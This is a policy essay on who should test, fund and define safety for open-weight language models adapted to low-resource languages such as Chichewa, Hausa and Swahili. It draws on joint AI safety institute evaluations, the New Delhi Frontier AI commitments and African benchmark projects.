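Upstream developers should run an adaptation test even though they can't foresee every use. Google could not have known that someone would build a Hassaniya model on Gemma 4, or what harms would matter in Mauritania, which is a good reason not to hold it responsible for every answer that model gives. But to run the test, Google only has to foresee that people will add languages.

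Another objection is that a company that gives its model away owes less than one that sells it. That seems right, but the company still owes something. Somebody who gives away an old car doesn't have to service it, but should mention that the brakes are failing. By the same reasoning, Alibaba doesn't have to pay for test sets in 40 languages, but it should publish any serious fault it has found. The objection is weaker when the company expects the free model to bring it customers.

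Heavy duties might also discourage companies from releasing models at all. Fadaee says that openness has declined over the last couple of years. That happened without any duty to test refusals after adaptation, so it can't show that such a duty would do harm, but it does suggest that companies need little reason to withhold a model. The cost of testing would be harder for a small upstream developer, such as a university, to bear than for Meta, so it makes sense to expect the adaptation test only from large companies.

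The remaining objection is that more help from upstream could leave less room for local judgement. If Google writes the safety data and the tests, adapted models inherit Google's idea of harm. Some supporters of upstream duties overlook this problem.

### What adapting developers could do in return

The most important duty for adapting developers is to compare the new model with its parent before release, in both English and the new language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives an idea of the minimum effort. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful prompts in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, which took about two hours on a consumer computer. The results exclude 25 prompts about copyright, which turned out to measure ability instead of safety. None of the 75 remaining English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 in the other languages.

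A test like this would catch a collapse in refusals but could miss a smaller decline. Even with no failures in 75 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%. The researchers also used software to translate the prompts and a small version of Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. Meta lists only one of the five non-English languages, Hindi, as supported by Llama Guard 3, so the labels in the other four are doubtful.

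Having native speakers read the answers would make the results much more reliable. Putting 75 prompts to two models in two languages produces 300 answers. At two minutes an answer, one person could read them all in 10 hours, and having three people each read them all would take 30 hours in total. A funded organisation such as Sunbird could manage that, but it is a lot for a student, and *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes many researchers in poorer countries as short of both computing power and labelled data.

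If the comparison shows a loss of safety, the developer should add safety examples. In the Indonesian repair, about 1,600 examples produced good results. Even a small team can name the exact parent model, since this takes only one line in the model card.

Adapting developers should also report faults upstream, because a fault inherited from the parent model may affect every other model built on it. The upstream developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can correct the model card and fix the next version. This works only if someone at the company reads the reports. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, cite research showing that technology companies consult civil society infrequently and follow up poorly. They want companies to tell the communities that helped them what has improved and by how much.

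### Local knowledge and the lack of alternatives

Upstream developers can't do all the work because they don't know enough about local harms. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries. A translated American health test might omit it. For Samiksha, a set of tests for Indian languages, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project consulted community health workers, who knew which words people use for their symptoms and how long they want answers to be.

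Adapting developers don't always have this knowledge either. The Microsoft lab that made the Chichewa model, for example, is far from Malawi. Local participation matters more than where the developer is based. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) reports that 155 specialists from six countries wrote the queries behind UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for African languages. In March 2026, the mobile industry association GSMA and Zindi, a network of African data scientists, launched a challenge to find faults in models in African languages. They plan to turn the results into a reusable benchmark.

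Demanding too much of adapting developers could leave people worse off. Zamir and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English. If nobody releases a Chichewa model, a Chichewa speaker may have to rely on one that barely understands the question. Olofsson cites a World Bank report that found AI tools for health, farming and education sometimes give dangerous answers in low-resource languages. For a parent asking about a child's fever, the adapted model is probably safer, even if it refuses too few harmful requests.

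The same reasoning doesn't work for deliberate misuse. A model that writes fluent Chichewa could be far more useful to a fraudster than one that writes it badly. A developer can't assume that better language ability makes up for missing refusals, since the people harmed by the missing refusals may not be the ones who benefit from the better language ability.

### Proposals that people have carried out

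| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Release the base model with the chat model | Meta, Google and Cohere did this for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Tiny Aya. OpenAI did not for gpt-oss. |
| Publish a recipe for adding a language | Microsoft's AI for Good lab published one, with code and models. |
| Share safety data in the new languages | The AfriGuard team did this for ten African languages. |
| Report refusals after a standard language adaptation | None of the model cards for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Tiny Aya includes this. |
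| Pay for test sets | Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helped to fund AfriGuard. |
| Compare the adapted model with its parent | Outside researchers have done this for a few models, mostly after release. |
| Name the exact parent model | Cohere did this for tiny-aya-fire. Sunbird's card for Sunflower is unclear. |

Governments have also jointly tested models in several languages through their network of AI safety institutes, which has published three joint exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

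Vij and colleagues describe the February 2025 multilingual exercise, in which Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. On average, human raters judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in other languages were within roughly 10 to 15 points of those in English. In Kiswahili (Swahili), the difference between the two models reached 31 points in one category.

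Developers choosing a base model to adapt to Swahili would want to know which of the two did better, but the institutes anonymised the results. They mainly wanted to improve testing methods, not rank models. Anyone could download and test these open models, though, so it is hard to see what the anonymity protected. The institutes did publish the prompts, so a developer with enough computing power could repeat the test. The institutes did not test any adapted model or measure how further training affects refusals.

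They advised developers to train and test with material written in each language from the start, especially for languages that a model officially supports. That emphasis leaves out most of the languages in this field, because people adapt a model when its developer doesn't support their language.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, several companies made a related promise at the India AI Impact Summit by signing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The two voluntary pledges are to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among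 the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules on AI, told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Such modest praise is about right, because companies may choose their own tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). A company could therefore satisfy the pledge with a translated knowledge exam that doesn't measure refusals. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the pledge but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. They ask for independent tests, regular publication of detailed results, and local experts to help design the tests as well as run them.

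The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects companies to report progress through existing channels, according to its summary of the summit, *The Big Picture*. One such channel is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments that began with the G7 countries. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, so it is early to judge the results.

Even if the companies keep their pledge, it covers only part of what adapting developers need. It applies to the companies' own models as released, so it wouldn't show how well a model still refuses harmful requests after someone adds a language. Telecom Live's list also doesn't include Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the base for Sunflower, AfriqueQwen and Sailor2.

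### Who should pay

Nearly everyone in this debate wants more testing in more languages. They disagree about who should pay for it, partly because whoever pays may gain influence over the results.

Adan and colleagues studied this in 12 African evaluation projects. They separated control over the design of a test from control over the computers, models and money needed to run it. Several teams designed their own tests but depended on free credits from technology companies. IrokoBench, for example, drew on five short-term sources of computing power, and Uhura tested OpenAI models with credits donated by OpenAI. The researchers rated such teams as only partly independent. They gave a high rating only to a speech recognition study by Sunbird and a study of opinions expressed in South African languages, where both teams controlled their own resources.

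Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Company money doesn't always lead to favorable results. Google.org helped pay for AfriGuard, but Azime and colleagues still published poor results for Google's Gemma 4. Having an outside fund distribute the money probably helps.

Open weights reduce the problem further, because a team that can run a model on its own hardware doesn't need the company's permission or credits. But hardware is still scarce. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

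Keeping the work going may be a bigger problem than influence. All 12 projects relied on temporary funding, and upstream developers keep releasing new models. A refusal test of Qwen2.5 is of limited use to a developer adapting Qwen3.5. Even the AfriGuard team, with two funders, tested refusals in only some of its models because judging the answers cost so much. Adan and colleagues recommend funding institutions for several years at a time instead of individual projects. Since upstream developers benefit from every adaptation, it may be fairest for them to help fund such institutions without choosing what gets tested.

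### Who should define harm

Olofsson argues that the real issue with language is control, though companies and governments treat it as a matter of coverage. A company can add Yoruba to a model without giving Yoruba speakers any say over what counts as a good answer. An unsigned summary accompanying a Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), similarly argues that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world, and India will inherit their decisions.

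The joint government tests show how this can happen even when everyone means well. In the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found no record that the institute ran any models, and other institutes supplied the scoring tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice its mistakes had little control over it. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Canada's institute had a similar role. The records don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

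Azime and colleagues tried to combine both kinds of authority. They took categories of harm from an English benchmark and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, then revised them after meeting two specialists in African AI governance. They also drew on an African policy framework by Samuel Segun and others, and on an article from the think tank Research ICT Africa about the lack of African perspectives in AI safety. Models had the most trouble recognising the systemic and ethical risk categories, which suggests the consultation added something.

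Local control does not end the argument, however, because local people disagree too, and someone still has to decide who speaks for the community. The Thai annotators disagreed about the royal family, and Bhatia and colleagues give the example of reproductive health information in Tagalog, which some Filipinos would consider essential and others offensive. A government may also have its own reasons for calling criticism harmful.

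A workable division would be for upstream developers to supply refusals for harms that almost everyone recognises, such as fraud and child abuse, and for adapting developers to decide the disputed cases. Adapting developers would then need to be able to remove refusals as well as add them, which conflicts with tamper resistance. If a company managed to harden a model's refusal to discuss the Thai monarchy, a developer in Bangkok could not change it. Upstream developers who harden their models should therefore harden as few refusals as possible.

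### Should safety be a condition of release?

Olofsson wants governments to require high-risk AI systems to work reliably in all the languages of the people they serve, and says that no major jurisdiction does so now. This requirement is meant for systems in use, such as a tool for deciding insurance claims, and would be much harder to apply to the release of weights. No company could show that its model refuses properly in 7,000 languages, so a rule requiring this would end open releases.

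A narrower rule might require adapting developers to show that their model is at least as safe as its parent, but this would have blocked useful models. AfriqueQwen is safer than Qwen's chat model in Hausa but less safe in English, so its developers would have had to keep it from Hausa speakers.

Strictness still has some merit, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, and release is therefore a developer's last chance to prevent misuse. This matters most for dangers that only a few models pose, such as help with biological weapons. A small model that too readily writes phishing emails in Hausa does less damage, and withholding it would deprive people who want it for schoolwork or farming advice.

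For most adapted models, it seems better to require developers to publish a comparison with the parent model than to require a particular score. Volunteers could instead state that they haven't tested the model. Whoever deploys the model would face a stricter requirement. A hospital that wants to use an untested Hausa model with patients should have to test it first, and it is more likely than a volunteer to have the money and Hausa-speaking staff to do so.
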